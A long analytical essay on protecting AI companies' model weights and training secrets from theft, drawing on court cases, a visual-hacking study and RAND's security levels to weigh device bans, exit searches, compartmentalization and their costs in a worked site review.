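In the best-documented recent thefts, the thieves uploaded files, photographed laptop screens, or copied documents to their own devices. These cases mostly fit the prediction that if a secret's size decides how it can leave a building, people who steal documents should rarely need to carry anything past a guard. None of the thieves carried a leading model's weights out of a building.

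The table includes two cases from outside the AI and chip industries because physical objects mattered most in those cases. For companies without a compute hall, the last column assumes a ban around the servers or the production line.

| Case | What left | Route | Would a device ban there have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips and supercomputers | Upload to a personal cloud account | No |
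| Xuechen Li, xAI (alleged) | Confidential files about the Grok chatbot | Copying from a company laptop | No |
| TSMC | Files on its newest chipmaking processes | Photographs of screens | No |
| Chenguang Gong, defense research | More than 3,600 files on missile detection | Copying to personal storage devices | Only if nobody could open the files elsewhere |
| US Navy contractor | Computers and hard drives | Carried out and resold | No, though an exit search might have |
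| LLaMA, Meta | Weights of up to about 130 GB per model | Internet file sharing | No |

### Uploads and a disputed laptop

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that he moved the pages from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding was setting up an AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the pages to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning.

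At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages contain about 6 MB of text. Even if diagrams brought every page to 1 MB, the collection would be 2 GB, roughly a 780th of Kimi K3. Spread over a year, that is five or six pages a day, too little to trigger an alarm designed to catch terabytes of weights. A phone ban in the compute hall wouldn't have stopped Ding either, because he could open the files on an ordinary work computer.

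Google found the uploads late, with help from an event outside the company. According to the original indictment of March 2024, it learned at the end of December 2023 that Ding had appeared at an investor conference as the chief executive of a Chinese company. It then searched his past network activity and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year minus a day in prison, nearly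 $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case against Li is much less settled. Li was a senior engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and planned to join OpenAI. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential files from a company laptop to storage that Li controlled. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes the final dismissal, in June 2026, of a separate lawsuit that xAI brought against OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done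 so. The ruling did not decide whether Li took the files.

Lin had already dismissed an earlier version in February. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that the complaint pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight xAI employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. People who change jobs take what they remember with them, and it is often hard to separate their general expertise from the old employer's secrets.

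### Photographs of screens

The theft at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, is the clearest case of secrets stolen with a camera. Chen Li-ming was an engineer there before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which sells chipmaking equipment to TSMC. Domino Theory gives the court's account of what followed.

In August 2023 Chen met a former colleague in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. The colleague opened a file about the company's 2-nanometer process on a work laptop and let Chen photograph it with a phone. In May 2025 Chen photographed a file at the home of another employee, who had opened it through remote access. A third employee used a colleague's password to get into the company's database and sent Chen pictures of sensitive files, some of which concerned the generation of chips after 2-nanometer.

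Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron match its equipment to TSMC's needs and win more orders. The photographs included trade secrets about etching, the step that carves circuits into a chip, according to the Taipei Times (2026). A few requirements for one type of machine could be enough to help a supplier, even without the whole recipe for a chip, and those requirements might fit on a handful of screens.

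Chen's two photo sessions took place in a meeting room at headquarters and then in a private home. A phone ban on the production floor would have covered neither. A ban across the entire headquarters would have covered only the first, because TSMC let an employee open the file from home.

TSMC's internal monitoring detected suspicious patterns of data access in July 2025, according to Parameter, a less established source than the others here. If that is right, the company discovered the photography through its file-access records, nearly two years after the first session. Taking a photograph leaves no trace on the network, but somebody usually has to open the document first, and the company can record that.

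In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and the three TSMC employees to between two and six years. Domino Theory describes the case as the first use of Taiwan's National Security Act against corporate espionage in the chip industry. AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* reports that the court also ordered Tokyo Electron's subsidiary to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and a NT$50 million fine. The ruling was open to appeal. During the investigation TSMC said Chen had not passed the secrets to any third party, so the damage may have been limited.

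### Storage devices and hardware

Some secrets have left on portable storage. Gong, an engineer at a research company in the Los Angeles area, copied more than 3,600 files to personal storage devices. The files included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and for helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and received 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A ban on personal storage devices would have had to cover every room where Gong could open the files, and the computers would have had to block the devices in case Gong ignored the ban.

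Exit searches are best at catching hardware theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example of people removing devices from a site is a shipyard contractor who went to prison for stealing almost $600,000 worth of computer equipment from the US Navy. The contractor resold the equipment, which included hard drives and computers associated with sensitive systems. The motive seems to have been the hardware's resale value. AI sites face the same risk because server drives are expensive and easy to resell, and a thief who knows nothing about AI could take a copy of a model by accident.

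Objects brought into a building can also expose secrets. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal that contained a listening device. The device had no power source of its own and worked when someone outside directed radio waves at it. The Americans did not find it until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posing as aid workers planted listening devices in East Timor's cabinet room while renovating government offices, which let Australia overhear East Timor's discussions during oil treaty talks between the two countries. A rule against personal electronics would not obviously apply to a wooden plaque or a builder's tools. Both operations targeted conversations, which at an AI company could easily contain a compact secret.

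### The weights that did get out

The best-known leak of model weights did not require anyone to enter a building. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models offered to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on a public forum, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another.

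The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, or 130 GB at 16 bits each. It would have fitted easily on a memory card of the time, but nobody needed one. A connection of one gigabit per second can move 130 GB in about 17 minutes. The same connection could move Kimi K3 in roughly three and a half hours, slightly less than it would take to write the file to a microSD card at the UHS-I limit. Guarding card slots therefore gains a site very little if it leaves a fast outgoing connection unwatched.

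LLaMA is an imperfect comparison for a secret model because Meta had already sent the files to many outsiders. But it shows that large weights can spread widely without anyone carrying them, and that a developer can't recall them afterward.

### Thefts that nobody noticed

All these cases have one thing in common, which is that somebody found out. The routes that leave records are therefore overrepresented. Suppose that 100 employees upload secret documents and another 100 memorize them. If network records expose 30 of the uploads, and luck exposes one of the people who relied on memory, then 97 percent of the known thefts will be uploads, even though the two routes were equally common. (The numbers are invented, but the real imbalance could be larger.)

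Known thieves also tend to have drawn attention to themselves after the theft. Ding advertised a company to investors, and an engineer who joins a competitor gives the old employer a reason to check the logs. An intelligence service that has obtained a training method would try to avoid such attention. Companies may also prefer to keep quiet about a theft or settle it privately, because customers and investors would learn from a lawsuit that the company's security had failed.

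For the same reason, the fact that none of these cases involves someone carrying out a model is weak evidence that nobody has done it. Few sites hold weights worth that much, and single cards big enough for a model like K3 are recent. A thief who succeeded could use the model privately for years. The cases are good evidence of what can happen, but a reviewer can't use them to work out how often each route is used.

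### An experiment in reading other people's screens

Staging thefts avoids the problem of undetected ones, because the thief reports every success. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, staged thefts in offices to study what it called visual hacking, which means getting information from screens, desks and printers by looking at it. 3M's *Experiments conducted in eight countries reveal high risk of low-tech hacking methods* (2016) gives the combined results of 157 trials at 46 companies. The researchers captured sensitive information in 91 percent of the trials. In 68 percent, no office worker questioned or reported the researcher.

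Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite this work as evidence for shoulder surfing, and write that 49 percent of the attempts were completed in less than 15 minutes. But in the original study, 49 percent is the share of attempts in which the researcher completed the *first* visual hack, obtaining one piece of information, within 15 minutes. In the American part of the experiment, working through all the tasks took an average of 127 minutes.

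That part is the easiest to assess, because the Ponemon Institute's *3M Visual Hacking Experiment* (2015) sets out its methods in detail. It covered 43 trials at eight companies. A manager who was in on the secret introduced the researcher as a temporary worker, with a badge and a desk. The researcher then did three things in full view of the staff:

- walked around the office noting what was visible
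- put a stack of documents marked "confidential" into a briefcase
- photographed a computer screen with a phone

(Confusingly, the report also states that the researcher was not allowed to capture images by camera.)

A trial counted as a success if the researcher recorded even one type of business information. The most common find was a contact list or staff directory, which is far less sensitive than a training method. Ponemon classed only 34 of the 168 items as sensitive. But nearly half of those 34 were login details, which can give access to much more information. Just over half of the 34 came from computer screens.

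Staff confronted the researcher in 13 of the 43 trials and alerted a manager only once. Confrontation seems to have helped somewhat. The researcher collected an average of 2.8 types of information when somebody objected and 4.3 when nobody did. The researcher also collected more types in open-plan offices than in traditional ones, 4.4 against 3.0.

3M, which sells privacy filters that make a screen hard to read from the side, paid for the study. The data give little evidence that the filters work. Ponemon split the trials into 23 where the office gave away a lot and 20 where it gave away less, and the percentages imply that each group included ten offices with filters. Filters may still be useful, but the sample was too small to show it.

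The companies had also volunteered, and Ponemon acknowledged that those that declined might have been quite different. Only one American trial took place in a research and development department. Six took place in data center operations, where the researcher picked up fewer types of information than average. The researcher got nothing in any of the three trials at a defense and aerospace company, which is probably the closest match in the sample to a well-guarded AI site. The 91 percent figure is useful evidence about ordinary offices around 2015, but it shouldn't be used as an estimate for a research floor where people expect spies.

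### What security experts worry about most

The other partial remedy for a biased record is to ask people who have seen cases that never became public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' panel consistently named human intelligence the highest-priority threat. This covers bribery, extortion, seduction, planting a job candidate, pressure on the organization as a whole, former employees, and coaxing secrets out of people in conversation. The panel rated human routes highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

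Secrets get out partly because people often don't know they are giving anything away. AI researchers are used to discussing their work and may not be sure which details their employer considers secret. At conferences, they meet strangers who have good reason to ask technical questions. Former employees may not realize that a habit they picked up in an old job counts as proprietary.

Some technical routes also scored highly. The experts thought even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and poisoned open-source software. Few amateurs could tamper with hardware before it reaches a company, because that takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

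According to one description in the report, each expert answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score would then mean that most experts thought an attack could work, but it wouldn't show how easy or common they thought it was. The panel's human-intelligence specialists could also have raised the scores of routes in their own field.

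The court cases support the panel's ranking, with some complications. Chen got the TSMC files through former colleagues, and without their help the phone would have been useless. Ding needed no help to copy Google's files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list his case under the risks from former employees, but he still worked at Google when he uploaded the files. Prosecutors said the uploads began when a Chinese start-up was courting him, so human contact may have given him a motive even though the files left over the network.

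## What a device ban protects, and which controls fit compact secrets

A device ban can keep people from leaving a room with exact copies, photographs or recordings, but once outside they can still write down what they understood or tell someone. A ban is therefore more useful for secrets that a thief needs exactly, such as an encryption key, which is useless with one wrong character. It does less to protect a training idea, which may still be very valuable with a few numbers missing.

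### Five objects at the door

The table assumes a room where staff read secret documents on company computers and guards enforce the ban.

| Object | What it could take | What a ban prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Photos of screens and whiteboards, recordings of meetings, and files if a computer will connect to it | All of these inside the room | Photographing the same document somewhere else |
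| Camera or smart glasses | Photos and video | Images of anything in the room | Describing the screen from memory |
| Memory card or stick | Any file that fits, from a key to a large model's weights | Copying to that card, if guards find it | Sending the file over the network |
| Laptop | Any file its owner can open | Copying to a private laptop | Leaving with a company laptop that already holds the file |
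| Paper notebook | A key, a page of settings, a short algorithm | Notes made while looking at the secret | Notes made from memory outside |

A phone combines a camera, a microphone, a drive and a radio, so banning phones removes more risks than banning any other object in the table.

A person with a video camera can copy an entire code base by filming a screen. At 50 lines a screen, 30,000 lines of code fill 600 screens, and a video that showed one screen a second would capture them in ten minutes. Smart glasses are hard for guards to deal with because they can look like ordinary glasses and the wearer may need the lenses to read. A site can ask staff who own them to keep an ordinary pair at work.

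For memory cards, a ban does less than blocked ports, because guards will miss some cards.

Company laptops are a bigger problem, because staff take them home with research files on them, and disk encryption doesn't stop the employees themselves.

Copying by hand into a notebook is practical for short secrets but not for long ones. At 100 characters a minute, someone could copy a 64-character key in under a minute and a 900-character training configuration in nine minutes, but the code base would take 250 hours. Device bans often cover only electronics, so a site that needs to protect exact numbers needs a separate rule for paper. It could issue notebooks that stay in the room.

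Sites can avoid arguing about each new gadget by basing the rule on what a device can do. *Portable Electronic Device (PED) Mitigation*, a sample table from US intelligence policy of 2005, allowed receive-only pagers and radios but prohibited radio transmitters and MP3 players, which are also storage devices. It had a separate entry for anything that records photos, video or audio, a description that fits today's smart glasses, though hardly anyone had them in mind at the time. The table also provided for medical devices, and a modern site needs such an exception too because many hearing aids and glucose monitors use Bluetooth.

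### The same secret in other places

A device ban protects only the room where it applies. In the compute hall it helps protect the weights, but few screens there show how the company trains its models. Researchers read and discuss training methods at their desks, on laptops and in meetings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list homes, shared workspaces and conference venues, which usually have weaker physical security than a company's offices.

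Some AI researchers have worked in even less controlled settings, where a rule at an office door could not have protected secrets on their screens. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that the firm Gladstone AI had learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. The article also mentions researchers working remotely from coffee shops.

Extending the ban to the research floor helps only if the documents stay there. In the TSMC case, an employee opened a secret file at home and let a former colleague photograph it. If a document is sensitive enough to justify a device ban in one room, computers outside that room shouldn't be able to open it. An auditor can test this by asking a researcher to try opening such a document from home.

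### Microphones and tampered devices

A ban also protects against outsiders who take control of an honest employee's phone, headset or watch. They could use it to listen to a research meeting without the owner knowing. Compressed speech takes roughly 7 MB an hour, and a phone can send it over its own mobile connection, which the company's network monitoring doesn't cover.

Such attacks don't always require a mistake by the owner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite eight Bluetooth flaws, disclosed in 2017, that affected 5.3 billion devices and let a nearby attacker take over a device without pairing with it. Manufacturers can fix such flaws, but new ones keep appearing, including one from late 2025 that allowed eavesdropping through Bluetooth audio devices.

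Accessories can also be dangerous. USB cables with hidden chips that give an attacker access to a computer cost as little as $180. A site that bans personal cables and chargers can supply its own, so this is among the cheapest parts of a device ban.

The room's own equipment needs the same attention. In 2018 researchers disclosed flaws that could have let attackers use Crestron touch panels, then common in conference rooms, for covert monitoring. In 2021 attackers gained access to video from customers of Verkada, a security camera maker. Keeping phones in lockers outside a meeting room does not remove the microphone in a networked speakerphone on the table.

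### RAND's measures for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce most of their controls on objects at ISL3:

- Staff may not use USB drives or other removable media with systems that handle insights, apart from a few monitored exceptions.
- Personal devices may not connect to research systems.
- Software limits or blocks screenshots, printing, and copying text into programs the company doesn't manage.
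- Staff lock away printouts, notebooks and removable media when they aren't using them, and don't leave secrets on whiteboards.
- Nobody can read a screen or whiteboard through a window.

Security staff also make random checks of workspaces and devices. But these rules mostly govern what a device may connect to. A researcher at ISL3 may still have a private phone on the desk, and could use it to photograph the screen even if screenshots are blocked. ISL3 is supposed to thwart insiders, so the company has to cover this gap by limiting who can open each document and watching for unusual access.

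ISL4 closes much of the gap. People leave private phones, laptops, wearables and USB drives in storage outside designated secure research areas. Guards check people on the way out for hardware, printouts and photographs, and may search bags and clothing. The company turns off Wi-Fi, fits privacy filters to exposed screens and holds its most sensitive discussions in soundproofed rooms. Staff can work remotely only from a few approved, fixed locations.

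Company-managed devices may still enter these areas. An auditor should ask whether they have working cameras and microphones, because a company phone can take photographs and record audio just as a private one can.

ISL4 also prevents anyone from opening the most sensitive insights alone. This two-person rule suits weights better than ideas. Two people can supervise a copy of the weights without learning anything useful, but if both have to read a training recipe, two people learn it instead of one. Where possible, the second person should approve or observe the access without seeing the content.

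At ISL5, staff may discuss or handle insights only in approved secure places and can no longer work on them remotely. Buildings that house the most valuable insights meet ICS 705, the US standard for rooms where officials handle especially sensitive intelligence. *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires solid walls, floors and ceilings that would show signs of a break-in. Rooms where people discuss secrets must keep others from overhearing them. Nobody may bring in a radio transmitter unless a qualified authority has judged the risk to be low.

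The standard warns that portable electronics can enable attacks on classified information, but it leaves the detailed rules to a separate document. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) has a chapter on devices that can record, which covers approved uses and levels of risk as well as prohibitions. An auditor who knows only that a company says a room "meets ICS 705" therefore doesn't know which devices people bring into it.

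An accredited room may not meet the current standard. The 2010 standard let facilities that were already accredited continue under their earlier requirements. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence gives all such facilities until the end of 2028 to comply. A company that rents space in an older building should ask which rules the facility follows.

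### Limiting who knows

Nobody can search a person's memory at the door, so a company that wants to protect an idea has to limit how many people learn it. Suppose that everyone who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent, but if 20 people know it, the chance is 2 percent. (The real improvement would be smaller, because a determined attacker would concentrate on those 20.)

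This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues center their framework on compartmentalization. They illustrate it with a fictional company whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power. To decide what data to collect next, a researcher on the data team needs to know only how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

An employee needs to know how efficiency varies with the data. With no compartments or basic security, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company has secured its systems, but she and every other employee can still open the full recipe in an internal repository. At ISL2, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary that answers her question, so she never sees the recipe.

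The higher levels make this separation harder to break:

- At ISL3, each compartment has a code name, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement. The summary travels through a channel that records it, and the first transfer between the two teams sets off an alert.
- At ISL4, two people on the training team approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every server on the data team still can't read the recipe. The summary carries a hidden marker that identifies its recipient.
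- At ISL5, the researcher doesn't even know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people deliver it by hand on removable media.

Most of the protection against what she could carry out in her memory comes at ISL2, when she receives a summary instead of the recipe. That step requires a manager to have a short conversation. The later measures mainly stop people from getting around the rule. They also help investigators, because someone who asks several compartments for information leaves a pattern of requests even if each one looks reasonable.

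Because drives are delivered by hand at ISL5, even the strictest site can't ban them all. Guards need a way to confirm that a particular drive is allowed to leave one area and enter another.

RAND's ISL4 measures also include "canary traps", which are slightly different versions of a secret that the company gives to different people. If one version turns up elsewhere, the company knows whose copy leaked. This should work well for copied files, but it may fail for a recipe someone remembers, because an obvious way to mark a recipe is to change a number, and people tend to forget exact numbers. The company also has to make sure its own researchers don't train a model on the altered version.

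Some secrets, such as the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, are too small to split up. Even if the company built a tool that recommended a model size and an amount of data without explaining why, anyone could find the ratio by dividing the number of tokens by the number of parameters. Compartmentalization can protect such a secret only by reducing the number of planners.

Compartments can also hinder research. OpenAI's version, which it calls "tenting", walls off code, data and even conversations between teams, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only staff cleared for the o1 project could discuss that early reasoning model in shared office areas during its development. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI has since refined the policy.

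As that complaint shows, an all-or-nothing system has no way to give someone a single fact. Under such a system, the company in RAND's example would have to show the data researcher the whole recipe or leave her to guess. Someone on the training team has to spend time writing summaries, and if a company doesn't plan for this work, people will probably share the full document instead.

AI assistants can undermine compartments without anyone intending it. A coding assistant that can search a company's entire code base may suggest lines from a project its user isn't allowed to open. Fortune (2026) describes the same dilemma for intelligence agencies, where an assistant must learn enough secrets to do its job but may reveal them in response to the right prompt. ISL4 prohibits coding assistants that communicate with outside vendors. A company's own assistant also needs limits, such as searching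 only the files its user may open.

### Targets against controls

The table rates how much each control helps protect a secret in a given form. The ratings are rough judgments and assume that staff enforce the control wherever the secret exists in that form.

| Target | Device ban | Closed ports, no removable media | Exit screening | Encryption with guarded keys | Monitoring of reads and uploads | Compartmentalization |
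|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | Some | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Small model or add-on | Some | Strong | Little | Strong | Some | Some |
| Encryption key | Some | Little | Little | Strong, if no person ever sees the key | Little | Strong, if the company splits the backup |
| Code base | Some | Strong | Some | Some | Some | Strong |
| Page of settings, slides or pseudocode | Strong | Some | Little | Little | Some | Strong |
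| Spoken discussion | Some | None | None | None | None | Strong |
| Idea in people's memories | None | None | None | None | None | Some |

Device bans are most useful for protecting the page of settings, because a photograph is the easiest way to copy it exactly. They rate lower for the code base, because a thief could also upload it, and for weights, because blocked ports and guarded keys stop the copying earlier.

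Exit screening never rates higher than "some", because a thief can take most compact secrets without carrying anything large enough for guards to find.

Compartmentalization is the only control that can keep people from learning a secret idea in the first place. Once they know it, training, confidentiality agreements and reminders when they leave the company can help protect it.

### RAND's objection to such a table

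Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework gives a full set of measures for each class of attacker rather than matching controls to types of insight. They consider such a mapping "incomplete and potentially misleading" because a single training recipe can exist as code, as a document and in people's memories.

The table above sorts secrets by form, so it has no row for training recipes. A reviewer would look up a recipe under code, documents, discussion and memory. This answers part of the objection, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use form similarly when they suggest drawing compartments around code, documents and unwritten knowledge.

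The reply works best in rooms where a secret has only one or two forms. In a storage room with no screens, training code exists only as files on drives. Encryption, an inventory and exit checks suit that room, while soundproofing would not protect the code.

The reply is much weaker for a research floor. Code there can be displayed on a screen, remembered by someone who reads it, or discussed when someone asks about it. A reviewer therefore has to list every form the secret could take in a room, as well as its stored form. That list includes nearly every row, and the matching controls are close to RAND's full set.

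A reviewer can also miss a place where a secret is recorded. A company may know about the repository and the design document but not about a chat message that summarizes both. Controls that perfectly match the known forms would still leave that message unprotected.

A single reliable control can stop the theft of model weights, because a thief has to meet several conditions and the control only needs to block one. This doesn't work for an idea that exists in several forms, since a thief can take whichever form is left unprotected. Suppose that code, documents and people's memories each have an independent 10 percent chance of leaking the idea in a year. The chance that it leaks is then 27 percent, and perfect protection for the documents only lowers that to 19 percent.

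RAND's objection therefore holds against using such a table to declare a secret safe. A reviewer should judge a secret by its least protected form. The table is still useful for finding forms that have no protection and controls that do nothing for the target a site cares about.

### What the controls cost

RAND's panel split over soundproofing, shielded rooms and other costly physical measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that, on measures that greatly reduce productivity, experts on both sides generally didn't deny that strong security was necessary or that it was burdensome. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden for a particular organization.

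The Office of the Director of National Intelligence advises including radio shielding in the original building plans where a room needs it, because adding it later costs significantly more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that facilities for ISL5 can take years to build and approve, so a company that expects to need them may want to reserve suitable space long before it decides on the rest.

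Brundage is more concerned about the harm to research. Employees get annoyed when a company asks them to use a work phone or two-factor login, and asking them to leave their electronics outside the office is a much bigger request. With compartments, fewer people look at each problem. No company in a close race could accept a measure that slowed research by half or annoyed researchers so much that they all joined a competitor.

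Brundage also thinks AI companies can't require security clearances for everyone, because so many of their essential staff are not US citizens. RAND's ISL5 includes such a requirement for access to certain insights. Brundage thinks some extreme measures could destroy the lead they are meant to protect.

Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” Considered Pointless*, doubts that secrecy is worth the trouble even for weights. Muffett compares weights to the source code of the Unix operating system, which AT&T and other vendors gave to universities under severe legal restrictions. People largely ignored the restrictions and copied the code, and the freely available Linux eventually replaced most versions of Unix. Muffett concludes that companies should compete by being open and moving quickly.

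Unix is a poor comparison for weights, because universities needed to read its source code for research, whereas hardly anyone needs to read a model's weights. Many researchers do need to read training methods, so the comparison suits them better. But even for training methods, the argument is about which companies win in the market, and it doesn't address techniques that a government might want to keep from a hostile state.

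A simple comparison shows when Brundage's concern about cost should decide the matter. A measure is worth adopting if

reduction in the yearly chance of theft × loss from a theft > share of research lost × yearly research budget

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research, and strict rules for all 1,000 researchers would slow their work by 5 percent. The rules would cost $100 million a year. If they reduce the chance of losing a $300 million secret by 20 percentage points, they save $60 million on average, so the company should reject them.

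Now suppose that only 50 people know the secret and the rules apply only to them. If research spending is the same for everyone, the cost falls to $5 million a year. The benefit will be somewhat less than $60 million, since other people may pick up parts of the secret, but it could be far smaller and still justify the rules. (The formula leaves out the cost of construction and of researchers who quit, both of which could be large.)

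Brundage accepts that some algorithmic secrets are probably worth protecting for a time. Compartmentalization makes this practical, because the company can limit device bans, exit searches and soundproofed rooms to a small group. The ISL2 measures impose little burden on everyone else: sharing sensitive work only with those who need it, training staff to recognize what is secret, and promptly ending the access of people who leave.

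## A worked example: reviewing the rules of one site

The site in this example is invented, as are its staff numbers and the time each control takes. It belongs to a company whose leading model has 10 trillion parameters, stored at 4.5 bits each, so the weights take up about 5.6 TB. The company wants to withstand criminal syndicates and its own insiders, which together make up the third of RAND's five classes of attacker.

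The site has a compute hall, a research floor, and a room where staff repair or dispose of drives. Its only rule on carried objects bans phones in the compute hall. People may still bring a laptop or a memory card into the hall, and they may bring anything into the other two areas.

### What each area holds

A reviewer starts by walking through each area and writing down every form in which something valuable exists there.

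| Area | What is there | Who can see or handle it | What the phone ban stops | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute hall | Encrypted weights, 5.6 TB; screens that show temperatures and faults | 40 technicians, none with read access | Photos, recordings and copying to a phone | Laptops, drives and cards; the network |
| Research floor | Training code, 1.5 MB; a one-page training recipe, about 1 KB; slides, whiteboards, conversations and memories | 300 researchers, plus visitors and cleaners | Nothing | Photos, uploads, notes, talk, and laptops that go home |
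| Repair room | About 120 encrypted drives of 8 TB or 245 TB, most with at least one full copy of the weights | Six staff, couriers and manufacturers' technicians | Nothing | Walking out with a drive |

The list for the research floor needs one more check. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A single readable copy on the floor would let a thief avoid the hall's protections. Searching the floor's computers for files larger than 10 GB should find any full copy stored in large files, as well as most small models. Suppose this search finds nothing.

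The site has banned phones in the hall, the one area with almost nothing to photograph. RAND's general bans on devices begin at level 4, so the company has adopted part of a level 4 measure there while skipping level 2 and 3 measures on the research floor.

### The compute hall

Suppose a technician ignores the rule and brings in a phone. A phone with 512 GB of storage could hold less than a tenth of the weights. Three of the largest phones could hold all of them, but the servers' ports are closed, the technician's account can't read the file, and the key never leaves its hardware security module.

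The phone ban therefore helps protect the weights only if other controls fail. If the port controls and the encryption each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, independently, both would fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. Even a perfect phone ban would remove only the share of that risk that involves phones, and the current rule lets the same technician bring in a memory card.

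Encryption and the lack of direct read access do the most to protect the hall, so the reviewer should confirm that both work as described. They mainly inconvenience researchers, who have to study the model through approved tools. Closed ports give the next most protection. If they add half an hour to each of 15 repairs a week, technicians spend an extra seven and a half hours on repairs.

The network is the largest gap. At 10 gigabits per second, the hall's connection could send out the 5.6 TB of weights in 75 minutes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of a standard for RAND's highest security level. It calls for a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the area that holds the weights. At 1 megabit per second, sending the weights would take about 520 days, or 52 days if a thief needed only a tenth of the file. That connection could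 still carry 125,000 characters of text a second, which is plenty for 300 researchers but not enough for a popular public service.

The drawback is that nobody can quickly send a new version of the model to another site. Thiergart and colleagues would have staff use encrypted physical media to move anything over the limit, so people would sometimes carry weights out of the building even under their draft.

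They would also require two authorized people to be present at all times and a cleared employee to escort every vendor. This could double the staff needed on a quiet night shift. A company at level 3 could limit the two-person rule to work inside an open server. The rule is most useful there because, as the draft points out, makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

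A hall that only runs finished models could go further. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites for this, but says that their fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. The invented company also trains models in its hall, so it needs more flexibility.

The phone ban comes last. If each of the 40 technicians stops at the lockers four times a day for two minutes, the stops take a total of 5 hours and 20 minutes daily. The reviewer would probably keep the ban but extend it to all personal electronics and storage, since people who already stop at a locker can leave a laptop there too. If the company had to cut a control, it should cut this one first.

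### The research floor

All 300 researchers can open the training recipe, although only 25 need it for their work. Anyone on the floor can photograph it, and anyone with a company laptop can read it at home.

The obvious response is to extend the phone ban to the whole floor. At the same two minutes a stop, that would take 40 hours of researchers' time a day, or 1.7 percent of their working hours, and they could still photograph the recipe at home. A better plan starts with the recipe's readers, in this order:

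1. Restrict the recipe to the 25 people who need it. If everyone who knows it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it each year, the chance of a leak falls from 26 percent to 2.5 percent. (People who have already read it will remember some of it, so the full benefit comes only with the next recipe.) The other researchers will sometimes need a summary. At 25 requests a week and half an hour each, writing them takes about 12 hours.
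2. Let the recipe open only on company computers in one room. The 25 readers can no longer work on it from home or bring it up in an ordinary meeting.
3. Block removable media on those computers and monitor uploads. Staff will need a way to request exceptions, and somebody has to deal with false alarms.
4. Ban phones, cameras, smart glasses and private notebooks in the room. With the same locker stops, this costs the 25 readers 3 hours and 20 minutes a day in total.
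5. Clear the desks and whiteboards every evening, at a cost of perhaps five minutes a person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend random spot checks as well, with the results tracked over time so that the company can see which problems keep coming back.

The device ban is only fourth because it does little until the second step keeps the recipe in the room.

The company can leave out exit searches for now, because guards are unlikely to find a one-page recipe.

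### The repair room

One 245 TB server drive could hold about 43 copies of this model. Keeping such drives in a repair room is acceptable only if nobody can read them and somebody would notice if one disappeared, and a phone ban helps with neither condition.

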